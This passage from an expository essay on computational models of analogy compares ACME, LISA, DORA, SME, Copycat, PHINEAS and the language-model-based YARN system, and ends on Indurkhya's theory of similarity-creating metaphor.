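With the small weight, Fluffy–Fluffy rises at first, but the two correct pairings push it below zero by round 4. With the large weight, it gets so far ahead in the first round that the correct pairings never recover. The outcome flips at a weight between 0.15 and 0.2.

In the second run, the network matches the two chases but not the chasers, which violates parallel connectivity. SME would never return such a mapping, but people sometimes do something similar, like the children who paired the two medium boxes. On this theory, those children and an adult could differ only in their weights.

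That flexibility also makes the theory harder to test. With one set of weights ACME can match items by their relations, and with another by their appearance, so reproducing either result is only weak evidence for the theory unless the weights were chosen independently of that result.

### Who is Barebrute?

The role of purpose is easier to test, because experimenters can change people's goals without changing the analogy. *Distributed Representations of Structure* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1997) describes an experiment by Barbara Spellman and Holyoak in which people read about countries on two planets. On the first planet, Afflu is richer than Barebrute, and Barebrute is militarily stronger than Compak. On the second, Grainwell is richer than Hungerall, and Millpower is militarily stronger than Mightless.

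Barebrute is poor like Hungerall and strong like Millpower, so structure and similarity support both pairings equally. When the task made people think about economics, 43 percent paired Barebrute with Hungerall and 35 percent with Millpower. When it made them think about military matters, 29 percent chose Hungerall and 65 percent chose Millpower.

ACME reproduced this effect of purpose once Spellman and Holyoak assumed that people inhibit information that is less relevant to their goal. A purpose can therefore determine which of several equally good mappings the network settles on, as it does in people. But the program doesn't work out which facts are relevant to a goal, so the simulation tests how relevance affects a mapping without explaining where relevance comes from.

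### A puzzle that ACME finds too easy

By 1997 Holyoak had become a critic of his own program. Hummel and Holyoak's main objection is about working memory, the small amount of information that a person can actively keep in mind at once. One of the puzzles Holyoak and Thagard had used to show off ACME illustrates the problem. It asks which boy corresponds to which dog, and which property to which property:

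```
boys:  SMART(Bill), TALL(Bill), SMART(Steve), TIMID(Tom), TALL(Tom)
dogs:  HUNGRY(Rover), FRIENDLY(Rover), HUNGRY(Fido),
       FRISKY(Blackie), FRIENDLY(Blackie)
```

The only mapping that preserves the structure pairs Bill with Rover, Steve with Fido and Tom with Blackie. Smart goes with hungry, tall with friendly and timid with frisky. The two members of each pair have nothing in common except their place in the pattern.

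For a puzzle with five short facts about boys and five about dogs, ACME needs 43 units: 9 for the pairs of boys and dogs, 9 for the pairs of properties and 25 for the pairs of statements. It updates all the units together and solves the puzzle as easily as it solves a meaningful analogy. Most of the eight college students who tried the puzzle also solved it within three minutes, but apparently in a different way. Hummel and Holyoak, who call their evidence informal, say that people tend to notice that Steve and Fido each have only one property, then work through the consequences step by step as they would with a logic puzzle.

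ACME's method works the same way on a network of 10 units as on one of 10,000, so it doesn't explain why people would find large analogies harder than small ones, or why they would get worse when distracted. This is a problem even though the 43 units may not have to be in working memory, since brains do a lot in parallel that people aren't aware of. SME has the same problem. Processing an analogy in smaller pieces reduces the load, but then the modeler has to decide how big the pieces are.

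ACME is also too weak in one respect, because it can only match predicates with the same number of arguments. Given "Abe is tall" and "Bill is short" as the source and "Chris is taller than Dean" as the target, most people would presumably match Abe with Chris and Bill with Dean. ACME can't, because TALL has one argument and TALLER-THAN has two.

### Firing together

John Hummel and Holyoak's alternative, LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), represents meaning as a pattern of features. John might be *human*, *male* and *adult*, and the lover role might be *actor*, *emotion* and *positive*. This makes similarity easy to handle, because similar things share features. But if the features of John, Mary, the lover and the beloved are all active at once, nothing distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

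LISA solves this with timing, treating features that fire at the same time as belonging together. For "John loves Mary", the features of John and of the lover fire together, then those of Mary and of the beloved, and the two groups keep alternating. For "Mary loves John", the same features fire in different combinations.

From recordings of brain cells in monkeys and cats, Hummel and Holyoak estimate that four to six groups can take turns before they start to overlap. That is enough for two or three relations with two arguments each. LISA's limit therefore comes from how it represents relations. However, applying findings about animal vision to human reasoning is a large step.

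One of the two situations, the *driver*, controls the process. Its statements fire a few at a time, and units in the other situation, the *recipient*, compete to respond. Suppose the driver contains "John loves Mary" and the recipient contains "Bill likes Susan" and "Peter fears Beth". John's features fit Bill and Peter equally well, but loving has more in common with liking than with fearing. "Bill likes Susan" therefore responds more strongly, and the network favors pairing John with Bill.

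LISA then strengthens the connections between units that were active together, such as John and Bill, and weakens competing connections. These connections record the mapping and guide later matches. If "Mary gave John flowers" fires later, it will tend to activate "Susan gave Bill candy" and not "Beth gave Peter a watch", because LISA has already matched Mary with Susan and John with Bill. LISA can therefore build a large mapping without representing all the possible pairings at once.

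LISA needs an extra step to handle relations between relations. It can't fire "Sam knows that John loves Mary" all at once, because John and Mary would have to fire separately as lover and beloved but together as the thing Sam knows. So it first fires "Sam knows something" and then fires "John loves Mary".

### What LISA gets right and wrong

LISA retrieves an analogy using the same features and competition it uses to map one. The main difference is that it can learn new connections only between situations already in working memory. This explains a puzzling result from Brian Ross, who taught students to solve probability problems and then gave them new ones.

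In one of the original problems, cars were assigned to mechanics. Some students later got a similar story with the roles swapped, so that mechanics were assigned to cars. Others got a story about a school, in which students were assigned to counselors. Those who got the similar story were 22 percentage points more likely to recall the right formula than those who got the school story, but 16 points less likely to put the right numbers into it. LISA shows the same reversal. Shared features dominate its retrieval because there are no learned connections yet, while during mapping those connections make it matter more who plays which role.

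Hummel and Holyoak knew of no earlier program that had simulated this pattern. It is better evidence than the planets example, where LISA gets the right result because they made the goal-relevant statements fire earlier and more often. In the Ross simulation, too, they wrote the features and made the statement about who is assigned to whom fire twice as often as the others. But they did this for both retrieval and mapping, so it can't by itself explain why the two differ.

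LISA can't reliably solve the boys-and-dogs puzzle when it processes one statement at a time, or even all five statements about the boys at once. It has to process all ten statements at once, which is well beyond its supposed limit. If "Fido is hungry" becomes "Fido is clever", which resembles "Steve is smart", LISA succeeds with one statement at a time.

Hummel and Holyoak argue that the failure supports LISA as a model, since people find the puzzle unnatural too. This is only partly convincing, because most of the students did solve it, apparently by counting properties and describing the boys and dogs in a new way, which LISA cannot do. LISA also cannot choose the order in which its statements fire, so the researchers supply it. That is substantial help, because the program's early matches bias its later ones.

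The limit leads to predictions about development. LISA can match "Abe is taller than Bill" and "Bill is taller than Charles" with "communism is left of socialism" and "socialism is left of capitalism" only if it can fire two of these statements before updating its connections. If it fires them one at a time, it can't reliably tell which person corresponds to which political system. Graeme Halford had argued that children begin to handle mappings this complex at about age five, as the amount they can consider at once increases. The later version described in Hummel and Holyoak (2003) also draws inferences, forms schemas and simulates some effects of brain damage on reasoning about relations.

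### What "parallel" means

Researchers describe ACME, SME and LISA as at least partly parallel, but different things happen at the same time in each.

In ACME, all the pairings influence each other in every round. A fact in one corner of the description can tip a choice in another, and the order of the facts makes no difference. SME's first stage also produces many pairs at once, but these pairs don't influence each other. In LISA, the units in the recipient compete in parallel to respond to whichever group is firing. Statements that fire before the next update don't affect each other's matches at all, and everything beyond that happens in sequence. (Copycat, the program for letter puzzles, runs many small processes in an interleaved order, and some of them are still working out the descriptions.)

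If people work in sequence, order should matter, and some evidence suggests it does. Mark Keane and colleagues found that people solved the boys-and-dogs puzzle faster when the lists began with Steve and Fido, who correspond. This fits LISA better than ACME. But Steve and Fido are also the only boy and dog with a single property, so putting them first may have helped by making that clue easier to spot. LISA reproduced the effect only after the researchers added a statement to each list marking which fact came first.

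Gentner and Forbus object that LISA selects a structure in one situation, the driver, and projects it onto the other instead of aligning the two symmetrically. The driver needn't be the source, however. The target typically drives retrieval, and either situation can then drive the mapping.

### Learning the relations themselves

LISA's researchers decided that a car has the features *inanimate*, *machine* and *transport*, and that loving shares more features with liking than with fearing. Its successor DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy) is meant to learn relations from examples, without anyone defining them first.

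DORA does this by comparing things. Suppose it compares a large dog with a large truck. The features they share get activation from both, so they become more active than the features that belong to only one. DORA creates a new unit and connects it most strongly to the most active features, which gives it a rough idea of "large". The unit may also pick up accidental features, such as a shared color, but further comparisons with other large things weaken these. Once DORA has learned separate roles such as "larger thing" and "smaller thing", and they repeatedly occur together, it can link them into a relation with two arguments.

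In *A theory of relation learning and cross-domain generalization*, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) propose that people apply knowledge to a new domain by drawing analogies over relations learned in this way. Their model learned relations from simple pictures, and what it learned while playing the video game Breakout carried over to Pong on first exposure. It also reproduces how children's grasp of relations develops. This is a stronger result than fitting an adult's choices with relations a researcher typed in, because the model had to learn the relations itself.

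DORA is limited because comparison can only pick out what is already in the features. If nothing in its input reflects size, it won't learn "larger than" however many dogs and trucks it compares. The problem of who describes the situation therefore remains, but it now concerns features rather than relations.

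## Building the descriptions during the search

SME, ACME and LISA all start from descriptions that researchers wrote for them. In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), Chalmers, French and Hofstadter argue that writing the description is the hard part of making an analogy, so a program that is given one starts with most of the work done. They want a program to work out how to describe two situations while it compares them.

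### What to include about an atom

They argue that which facts are relevant depends on the analogy. People probably keep one rich store of knowledge about DNA but draw on different parts of it for different analogies. Comparing DNA to a zipper relies on the fact that its two strands separate, while comparing it to a recipe relies on the fact that it carries instructions. Someone who writes a short description of DNA for a program has to choose which facts to include. If they include only the facts that the zipper comparison needs, they have done much of the analogy-making before the program starts.

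Chalmers and colleagues suspect that this happened with SME. Its results are very sensitive to small choices in how someone writes the descriptions, and in their view every published example had descriptions of just the right form. They also reject the obvious defense that a separate "representation module" could turn raw situations into descriptions for a matcher. They think perceiving a situation and reasoning about it can't be separated, even in principle.

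SME's comparison of the solar system with Rutherford's atom shows what is at stake. The two descriptions explain attraction differently:

```
solar system:
CAUSE(GRAVITY(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)),
      ATTRACTS(sun, planet))

atom:
CAUSE(OPPOSITE-SIGN(CHARGE(nucleus), CHARGE(electron)),
      ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron))
```

Gravity also acts between a nucleus and an electron, but the atom's description leaves it out. In *The computational modeling of analogy making*, French (2002) remarks that it is hard to know what SME would have concluded if the description had included it. By SME's usual rules, the two gravity statements would match. SME could then copy over the first CAUSE statement and infer that gravity causes the attraction between the nucleus and the electron. But the electric force in a hydrogen atom is about 10³⁹ times stronger than gravity, so gravity doesn't explain why the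 electron stays in orbit.

Leaving gravity out is sensible, but whoever does so already knows that gravity doesn't explain the orbit, which is a large part of what the analogy was supposed to help them learn.

### A world made of letters

A program that builds its own descriptions of the real world would need to see and hear, which was out of reach in 1992. Chalmers and colleagues therefore recommend a small artificial world, where the whole process might be manageable. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell had been building a program for such a world, Copycat, which solves letter-string analogies. Here is the simplest:

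> abc changes to abd. What does ijk change to?

Almost everyone answers ijl. Few people answer ijd, which changes the last letter to d, and even they tend to find it less convincing.

In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995) intend the letters to stand for other things. The relation between a letter and its successor represents any relation between two different things, such as "parent of" or "neighbor of", and a run like abc represents a family or a neighborhood. Copycat has information only about the order of the alphabet, its two ends, the positions of letters in a string, and small whole numbers. It has no information about how letters look or sound, and it can't use arithmetic facts, such as that t comes eleven places after i.

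Even so, the puzzles can be subtle. If aabc changes to aabd, what does ijkk change to? There are at least four reasonable answers:

- **ijkl** changes the last letter to its successor, as in the first string.
- **ijll** treats the two k's as a unit and changes both.
- **jjkk** matches the double a with the double k. The c at the other end then corresponds to the i, which changes to its successor.
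- **hjkk** makes the same match but also reads ijkk backwards, so the i changes to its predecessor.

Hofstadter and Mitchell call the replacement of one concept by a related one a *slippage*. The answer ijll requires "letter" to slip to "group of letters", while hjkk requires "rightmost" to slip to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". In the first puzzle, the same two slippages would turn ijk into hjk, which almost nobody would accept, because nothing in ijk suggests reading it backwards. So a program has to work out from the strings which concepts may replace which, rather than follow a fixed rule.

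### How Copycat works

Copycat has a network of concepts, a workspace where it builds descriptions, and a pool of small processes that do the building.

The network, called the *Slipnet*, contains about 60 concepts, such as "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Links join related concepts, and the shorter a link is, the more easily one concept can slip to the other. Unusually, the links change length during a run. Many links are labeled with a concept. For example, "opposite" labels both the link between "left" and "right" and the link between "successor" and "predecessor". When "opposite" becomes active, all the links with that label shrink, so one reversal makes others more likely.

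Each concept also has a fixed *depth*, roughly how far it is from anything that can be read directly off the letters. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than "a". Hofstadter and Mitchell made deep concepts stay active longer and resist slippage more because they think good analogies preserve what is deep and let shallow features change.

Copycat starts with bare letters in its workspace and adds three main kinds of structure. *Bonds* connect neighbors within a string, such as a and its successor b. Letters with the same kind of bond can form *groups*, such as kk or abc. *Bridges* connect counterparts in different strings, and together they make up the mapping. These structures are built in no fixed order, and a new bridge can change which groups Copycat builds next.

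Small processes called *codelets* do all of this work. A scout codelet checks whether a possible structure is promising and, if it is, adds another codelet to the pool to follow it up. An effector codelet builds or destroys a structure. Some codelets look for anything of interest, while active concepts in the Slipnet add others that look for one kind of structure. Once Copycat has found a few successor bonds, for example, "successor" becomes active and adds codelets that look for more of them.

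Copycat runs one codelet at a time, chosen at random and weighted by a number called its urgency. If the pool contains one codelet with an urgency of 60 and four with an urgency of 10 each, the first has a 60 percent chance of running next. If Copycat always ran the most urgent codelet, the other four might never run, and the program would never explore an idea that looked weak at first.

*Temperature* controls how random the choices are. It is high when the workspace is in disorder, as at the start of a run, and falls as Copycat builds a coherent description. At a high temperature, weak options have a fair chance against strong ones. At a low temperature, the strong ones nearly always win. One way to get this effect is to raise the options' scores to a power that grows as the temperature falls. If two options score 9 and 1, the stronger wins 75 percent of the time with a power of ½, 90 percent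 with a power of 1 and almost 99 percent with a power of 2. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

Temperature can also rise again. If Copycat gets stuck, a higher temperature makes it easier to tear down what it has built and start on a different description.

### The parallel terraced scan

Copycat's search method is called the *parallel terraced scan*. It explores many possibilities at once, but in stages, and a possibility gets a closer look only if it did well in the stage before. The early checks take little computation, so Copycat can run them even on unlikely possibilities. Fewer possibilities reach the later checks, which take more computation.

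Checking possible structures in stages saves effort. Suppose there are 100 structures, and that a quick check takes 1 unit of effort, a closer one 10 and a thorough one 100. Checking all of them thoroughly would take 10,000 units. If 20 pass the quick check and four of those pass the closer one, the total is 100 + 200 + 400 = 700. A quick check may reject a good structure. Copycat reduces this risk by making its decisions at random, so a structure that failed once may come up again later.

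Unlike ACME, Copycat never lists all the possibilities. Its workspace holds one description at a time, and scouts examine alternatives close to it.

### From ijk to xyz

A typical run on the first puzzle might go like this. The order varies from run to run, and the steps overlap.

1. Codelets find that b is the successor of a, that j is the successor of i, and so on. "Successor" becomes active, and more codelets start looking for successors.
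2. The bonds combine into two groups, abc and ijk.
3. Bridges form between a and i, which are both leftmost, between the middle letters b and j, and between c and k, which are both rightmost. No concept has to slip.
4. Copycat compares abc with abd and describes the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor".
5. It applies this rule to ijk and gets ijl.

Now suppose that abc changes to abd and the question is what xyz changes to. Everything goes as before until the last step, where Copycat needs the successor of z. A person might wrap around to the beginning of the alphabet and answer xya, but Copycat can't do this because its alphabet ends at z.

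One solution is to describe the change instead as "replace the rightmost letter by d". That gives xyd, which is a bit like answering ijd in the first puzzle.

Copycat can instead reconsider the mapping. The temperature rises, and Copycat breaks some of the old bridges. It can now use the fact that a is the first letter of the alphabet and z the last, which was irrelevant to ijk. If Copycat builds a bridge from a to z, "first" slips to "last" and "leftmost" slips to "rightmost". Both pairs are opposites, so "opposite" becomes active and the link between "successor" and "predecessor" shrinks. The c now corresponds to the x, and Copycat can read xyz from right to left, as a run of predecessors that starts at z. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

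If "rightmost" slips but "successor" doesn't, the result is yyz, for the same reason that some people answer jjkk in the puzzle about ijkk.

The answer wyz illustrates target resistance. When the target doesn't fit the rule, Copycat can redescribe the target, whereas SME works with whatever description it has. Hofstadter thinks the process is similar, in the abstract, to "a full-scale conceptual revolution" in science. That seems like a stretch. The program does have to discover that reversal is relevant, which the puzzle doesn't specify directly. But its network linked first with last, left with right, and successor with predecessor from the start, and it included the label that connects them. Scientists in the middle of a revolution don't usually have the old concepts already linked to the new ones.

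Because many of its choices are random, Copycat can answer the same puzzle differently on different runs. Hofstadter wants the spread of answers to resemble people's judgments. Obvious answers should come up often and far-fetched ones rarely. Subtle, elegant answers, presumably including wyz, should also be rare, but the program should rate them highly.

Hofstadter thought casual discussions with a few friends were enough to check this. He was more interested in brilliant minds, such as the physicist Richard Feynman's, than in the average of many people. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, object that this approach makes it hard to find out when one is wrong. Mitchell did run an initial experiment comparing Copycat with people, and Forbus and colleagues describe the results as mixed.

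### Taking turns

In the 1998 paper, the researchers behind SME reply to the whole critique. They agree that describing and comparing affect each other, and give a good example. Douglas Medin and colleagues showed people a drawing of a figure with an ambiguous bump. People who compared it with a three-pronged figure said both had three prongs, while those who compared it with a four-pronged figure said both had four.

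So the comparison changed the description, as the critics would expect, but Forbus and colleagues deny that describing and comparing must therefore be a single process. The lungs and the heart depend on each other completely, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying them separately. Similarly, one process could cautiously describe the drawing as a shape with some bumps. A separate matcher could then compare it with the three-pronged figure and infer that the drawing should also have three prongs. The first process could then recheck the bumps and group three of them together. Forbus and colleagues note that Mitchell's own analysis of Copycat separates the parts that build descriptions from the parts that compare them.

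This is a strong reply to the claim that describing and matching can't be separated even in principle, but a weaker one to the complaint that SME's researchers had left out the describing. Somebody would still have to build the describing process that the matcher could take turns with.

### A hot brick in cold water

Brian Falkenhainer, one of SME's creators, had in fact built a program in which they take turns. PHINEAS, from the late 1980s, learns physical theories by analogy, and it uses SME as one of its parts. In one test its input described how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. PHINEAS knew about liquids but had no theory of heat. It went through these steps:

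1. It tried to explain the changes with the theories it had, and failed.
2. It searched its stored examples for one with similar behavior and found a flow of liquid that made two pressures equal.
3. SME matched the two behaviors, pairing pressure with temperature.
4. Using these pairs, PHINEAS carried over the explanation of the liquid's behavior. This created a new process, which it named PROCESS-1 and which we would call heat flow.
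5. The new theory had gaps. Liquid flows along a path, for example, but what is the path between a brick and water? PHINEAS had stored facts that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an object immersed in a liquid touches it, so it could treat the contact as the path.
6. It simulated the new theory to check whether it would produce the observed temperatures.

Steps 3 to 5 can repeat, as each match raises questions and the answers allow further matches. Forbus and colleagues call PHINEAS "a solid refutation" of the claim that a general matcher combined with separate modules can't flexibly construct its own descriptions. They find it striking that the critics never discussed PHINEAS, even though the 1989 paper on SME had already described it.

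It does refute that claim, because PROCESS-1 wasn't in the input and PHINEAS arrived at it by switching between matching and describing. PHINEAS also tested its inference against what happened to the brick, which SME can't do alone.

However, PHINEAS did not have to work out that temperature mattered, because its input already described temperatures. It also found the liquid example using an index that sorted behaviors into types, such as two quantities approaching each other, so a cooling brick and two equalizing pressures were already classed together. Forbus and colleagues themselves consider this retrieval step the least psychologically plausible part of the program.

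### Whose concepts are hand-coded?

The reply also defends SME's ordinary inputs. Chalmers and colleagues had said that programs like SME use very small descriptions with the relevant information already selected. Forbus and colleagues answer that SME's inputs usually also contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, like the beaker's diameter in the water example, and that SME has to find the good mapping among many bad ones. Some inputs came from other programs, which had produced them for other purposes. They say an input represents what one person might have in mind about a topic on a particular occasion, not everything true of the situation.

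That last point is a fair answer to French's example, since few people who think about an atom have its gravity in mind. But it means that SME models what happens after someone has settled on a way of thinking about the atom. The misleading facts show that SME can reject some distractions, but the researchers chose them along with everything else, and they didn't include gravity.

Forbus and colleagues then make the same charge against Copycat. People wrote its concepts, the links between them and their depths by hand, and the only constraint on the numbers was that they should make the program work well. Forbus and colleagues call this "hand-tailoring of inputs to achieve particular results". Copycat also does little perception, because its input is a string of symbols rather than an image, so it cannot notice that b and p are the same shape flipped over.

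Forbus and colleagues use a puzzle to show the difference between SME and Copycat. If abc changes to abd, does "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? The answer is Mars, the next planet out. SME could find it by matching alphabetical order with distance from the sun, but Copycat would need a link between those two orderings before it started. Forbus and colleagues regard this as the ultimate inflexibility, because the most valuable analogies connect fields not previously connected.

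SME would also need human help with this puzzle, because someone would have to describe both orderings with the same relation, such as GREATER, for the match to work. Copycat's designers decide which concepts may correspond, while SME's users decide which things to describe in the same words. SME's way is more general, since one vocabulary can serve many comparisons, but it still relies on human judgment.

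Forbus and colleagues also compared the size of the problems that Copycat and PHINEAS handle. In the ijk puzzle, Copycat builds 15 relations among 9 items. The heat example in PHINEAS has 88 relations among 11 items, and PHINEAS's language has 174 relational predicates, compared with 26 in Copycat's. These figures are evidence against the criticism that SME works only on tiny descriptions, but they don't measure how much of the descriptions the programs built themselves.

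Copycat also leaves out memory. It compares the strings it is given and never has to retrieve a source. It doesn't learn either, because the Slipnet returns to the same state before every run. Hofstadter and Mitchell acknowledge this, but say that adapting concepts to a new context is also a kind of learning.

The small domain is harder to judge. Hofstadter and French (1992), in *Probing the Emergent Behavior of Tabletop*, applied the approach to a second small domain, in which the program finds correspondences between pieces of tableware. The design therefore isn't limited to letters. But people had to supply new concepts for the new domain, so Tabletop doesn't show that the design could grow to cover everyday knowledge.

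Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, had already called the dispute a "mistaken fight", and the two sides agree on a lot. Later researchers who used SME also took the problem of hand-coding seriously. *Spatial Routines for Sketches* says a key strength of its models, which work from line drawings, is that they avoid "the classic problem of hand-coded inputs". Drawings are a favorable case because a program can calculate from coordinates whether one shape is inside another, but no similar calculation shows that a raise is a reward for hard work.

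### Letting a language model write the descriptions

Language models can now write descriptions of that kind. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called YARN, in which a language model describes each story and a separate matcher compares the descriptions. YARN is close to the "representation module" that Chalmers and colleagues said couldn't exist.

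One of the stories is about Johnny, who has too many projects and short deadlines. He is stressed but keeps working hard, and his boss notices and offers him a raise. YARN first has the language model split the story into events, such as "Johnny had too many projects". Then the model describes the events at four levels:

- A general label for what happens, here "tasks workload".
- A label for the event's role and whether it is good or bad for the main character, here "struggle".
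- The event's place in the plot, such as main event, challenge or conclusion.
- A summary of each stage of the plot, here "work overload".

The matcher scores possible correspondences between events in two stories by how similar their labels are, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase. It then greedily builds a one-to-one mapping, much as the current SME does, and picks the story with the highest total score.

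Khojasteh and colleagues tested YARN on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One has very short stories with four options each. The other, called ARN, has longer stories with two options each. ARN separates near analogies, in which the correct story resembles the original on the surface, from far analogies, in which it doesn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-8B as the language model.

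| Method | Short stories (chance 25) | ARN, near (chance 50) | ARN, far (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, answering directly | 37 | 52 | 52 |
| Language model alone, reasoning first | 41 | 79 | 42 |
| Matcher with plain events | 17 | 67 | 24 |
| Matcher with general labels | 41 | 67 | 46 |
| Matcher with general and role labels | 46 | 63 | 47 |
| Matcher with stage summaries | 29 | 69 | 40 |

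On far analogies, the matcher scores 24 percent when given the plain events. This is well below chance, presumably because the wrong answer often looks more like the original story, so the matcher chooses it. General labels nearly double the score, and on the short stories they more than double it. The pattern is the same with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. On the short stories, the score rose from 16 percent with plain events to 45 percent with general and role labels, compared with at most 28 percent for the language model alone.

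These results support the critics on one point, because the matcher was the same throughout and the description determined whether it failed or earned a respectable score. They also support Forbus and colleagues, because the descriptions helped even though a separate module wrote them.

But the scores on far analogies are still slightly below chance. Better descriptions stopped the matcher from being systematically misled but did not make it good at the task. Both language models are also small, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best available model, which is much stronger, could describe a story.

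With Qwen, YARN beat chance on every part of ARN when the language model summed up each story in a single phrase. But one phrase per story leaves the matcher nothing to map. It only checks whether two phrases are similar, so the success came entirely from the descriptions.

That may be due more to ARN than to analogy. Its stories illustrate proverbs, and two stories count as analogous if they have the same message, even if their events don't line up. Khojasteh and colleagues doubt that this is a good test of mapping. They also have doubts about the short stories, where the right answer sometimes has the same grammar as the original. For example, "The judge made a sentence for the crime" goes with "The doctor made a diagnosis of the disease", and one can pick that answer from its grammar alone.

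### Which part went wrong?

Because YARN keeps the steps apart, its designers could trace errors to each of them, which would be much harder in Copycat.

Errors occasionally came from splitting the stories into events. The language model left events out, repeated them or changed who did what. For example, it turned a neighbor who had just graduated into a worker. In one case it added a husband's decision that wasn't in the story.

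Describing the events was harder. Some labels stayed too close to the wording. "Their second anniversary is tomorrow" became "relationship-anniversary", but the anniversary matters in the story because it is a success for a couple who have been through a series of hardships. Other labels were general but left out what mattered. "Lily told a joke" became "message speech", which omits that Lily was using humor to get through a difficulty. The model also often mislabeled results of earlier events as the situation at the start, or the reverse.

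The matcher made errors even with good descriptions. It could give a high score to a pair like "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" because the phrases contain related words. It also couldn't handle stories that make the same point through opposite outcomes, such as one about faithful children and one about unfaithful children.

In a preliminary experiment, Khojasteh and colleagues replaced the similarity score with one that can detect contradictions. Accuracy rose to 60 percent on the hardest part of ARN, where the wrong answer resembles the original story and the right one doesn't. Accuracy there had been about 41 percent with the general labels. So at least some of the failures on far analogies came from the matching, not the descriptions.

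SME shouldn't be blamed for the matching errors, however. YARN's matcher considers events two at a time, but it scores each pair only by the average similarity of its events to their counterparts. The score doesn't include whether one event caused the other, except as far as the labels reflect it. SME would compare the causes directly if something supplied them, but the language model had the most trouble with causes.

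The label for Lily's joke, "message speech," comes closest to the original argument. It is a fair description of telling a joke, and for some comparisons it would be the right one. But YARN describes each story separately, so it can't fit the description to the comparison. Khojasteh and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that future systems might describe both stories jointly. They also suggest trying Copycat's way of reasoning in place of their matcher.

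## Describing the target in the terms of the source

Long before YARN, Bipin Indurkhya's *Metaphor and Cognition* (1992) proposed fitting a description to a comparison by describing the target using the concepts of the source. On this view, a comparison can add parts to the target that no earlier description of it contained.

### The paintbrush as a pump

A product development team wanted to know why paintbrushes with synthetic fibers worked worse than those with natural ones. The natural fibers had frayed ends, so the team frayed the synthetic ones, which didn't help. Then someone suggested that a paintbrush might work as a pump. The others were shocked at first because the two seemed so unlike, but trying to make sense of the idea changed how they saw the brush. Capillary action draws paint into the spaces between the fibers. When the painter presses the brush against a surface, the fibers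 curve, and the curve creates a difference in pressure that pumps the paint out. The team then noticed that natural fibers form a gradual curve, while synthetic ones bend at a sharp angle.

Indurkhya, in *On the Role of Metaphor in Creative Cognition* (2010), takes this case from the philosopher Donald Schön as an example of a *similarity-creating metaphor*. Once someone has described the brush as a set of channels that squeeze out liquid, it resembles a pump, and SME could align the two. But the team's description did not include the spaces between the fibers, and the team made its discovery by adding them.

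"The sky is crying" works differently, because falling tears already resemble falling rain. Russell explains in *The Role of an Abstract Ontology in the Computational Interpretation* (2008) that the difference is one of degree. The more similarity a metaphor creates, the more of the source's structure people impose on the target, and the less they keep of the target's old description.

Philosophers had already claimed that metaphors create similarities, but Indurkhya (1992), in *Enter Similarity-Creating Metaphors*, complains that they largely took this for granted and offered at most a brief example. *Emergence of features in metaphor comprehension* (Gineste, Indurkhya and Scart-Lhomme, 2000) later reported experiments in which over 60 percent of the features people produced for metaphors were ones they didn't associate with either of the two things alone. This fits the theory but doesn't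 prove it, because people may know that a paintbrush has gaps between its fibers without listing that as a feature.

According to Indurkhya, such metaphors help because every description leaves something out. Calling an object a chair omits its color and material, and a description that includes those will omit something else. Usually this doesn't matter, because people's ordinary concepts keep the information that was useful in the past. But when a problem requires the missing information, matching can make things worse, because it finds sources that resemble the existing description and so strengthens it. An unrelated concept leaves out different things, so describing the target in its terms may recover the missing information.

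Nobody can tell in advance which metaphor will help, because that would require the missing information. Indurkhya accepts this and describes the method as trial and error. He thinks people use it sparingly, after easier methods such as ordinary analogy have failed.

### Spinner and the turning lines

The theory also has to explain why people can't describe just anything as anything else. In *An Interaction Theory of Metaphor* (1992), Indurkhya answers that people choose the concepts, but reality determines the structure they see when they apply them. The team could count the gaps as channels, but whether paint would flow through them didn't depend on that choice.

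A mind has *concept networks*, made up of symbols and of operators that lead from one symbol to another. A network has no meaning until what Indurkhya calls the *cognitive relation* links its symbols to things in experience, and its operators to actions and other changes. A network is *coherent* if its structure matches that of the experience it describes, which makes it useful for prediction. When a network stops being coherent, *projection* can repair it by keeping the concepts and changing what they refer to, or *accommodation* can repair it by changing the concepts to fit the experience.

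His example, described in Eileen Way's 1993 review of *Metaphor and Cognition*, is Spinner, a simple creature in a flat world of straight lines. Spinner has five light-sensitive cells, which can also emit puffs of air. A puff makes the line in front of it spin. Spinner can't see which way a line points, only the pattern of light on its cells. Two orientations may produce the same pattern, but Spinner can still form a separate concept for each if they behave differently. It can also use one concept for several patterns.

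Here is a simplified version, with patterns and numbers chosen for illustration. Spinner has three concepts, A, B and C. It expects a puff to turn A into B, B into C, and C back into A. The line shows patterns 1, 2 and 3 in that order, so Spinner uses A for 1, B for 2 and C for 3. Then its world changes in one of these ways:

| Patterns that successive puffs now produce | Ways to apply the three concepts to them | Ways that predict every puff correctly |
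|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, then 1 again | 27 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, then 1 again | 729 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, then 1 again | 81 | 0 |

If the line simply turns the other way, Spinner can use B for pattern 3 and C for pattern 2. This is projection, because A still leads to B and B still leads to C.

Projection also works with six patterns, but Spinner has to group them. It can use A for 1 and 4, B for 2 and 5, and C for 3 and 6. Spinner had not paired the patterns this way before, so in a sense its concepts have created the similarity between patterns 1 and 4. But the grouping isn't arbitrary, because all three successful assignments use the same pairs and differ only in which pair gets which concept.

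With four patterns, no way of applying the concepts works, so Spinner has to accommodate, for example by adding a concept D between C and A.

A more complex mind would have many layers of such networks. A concept could then apply to the contents of another network instead of directly to sensations, which is how Indurkhya fits metaphors about abstract things into the theory.

### Projection is not inference

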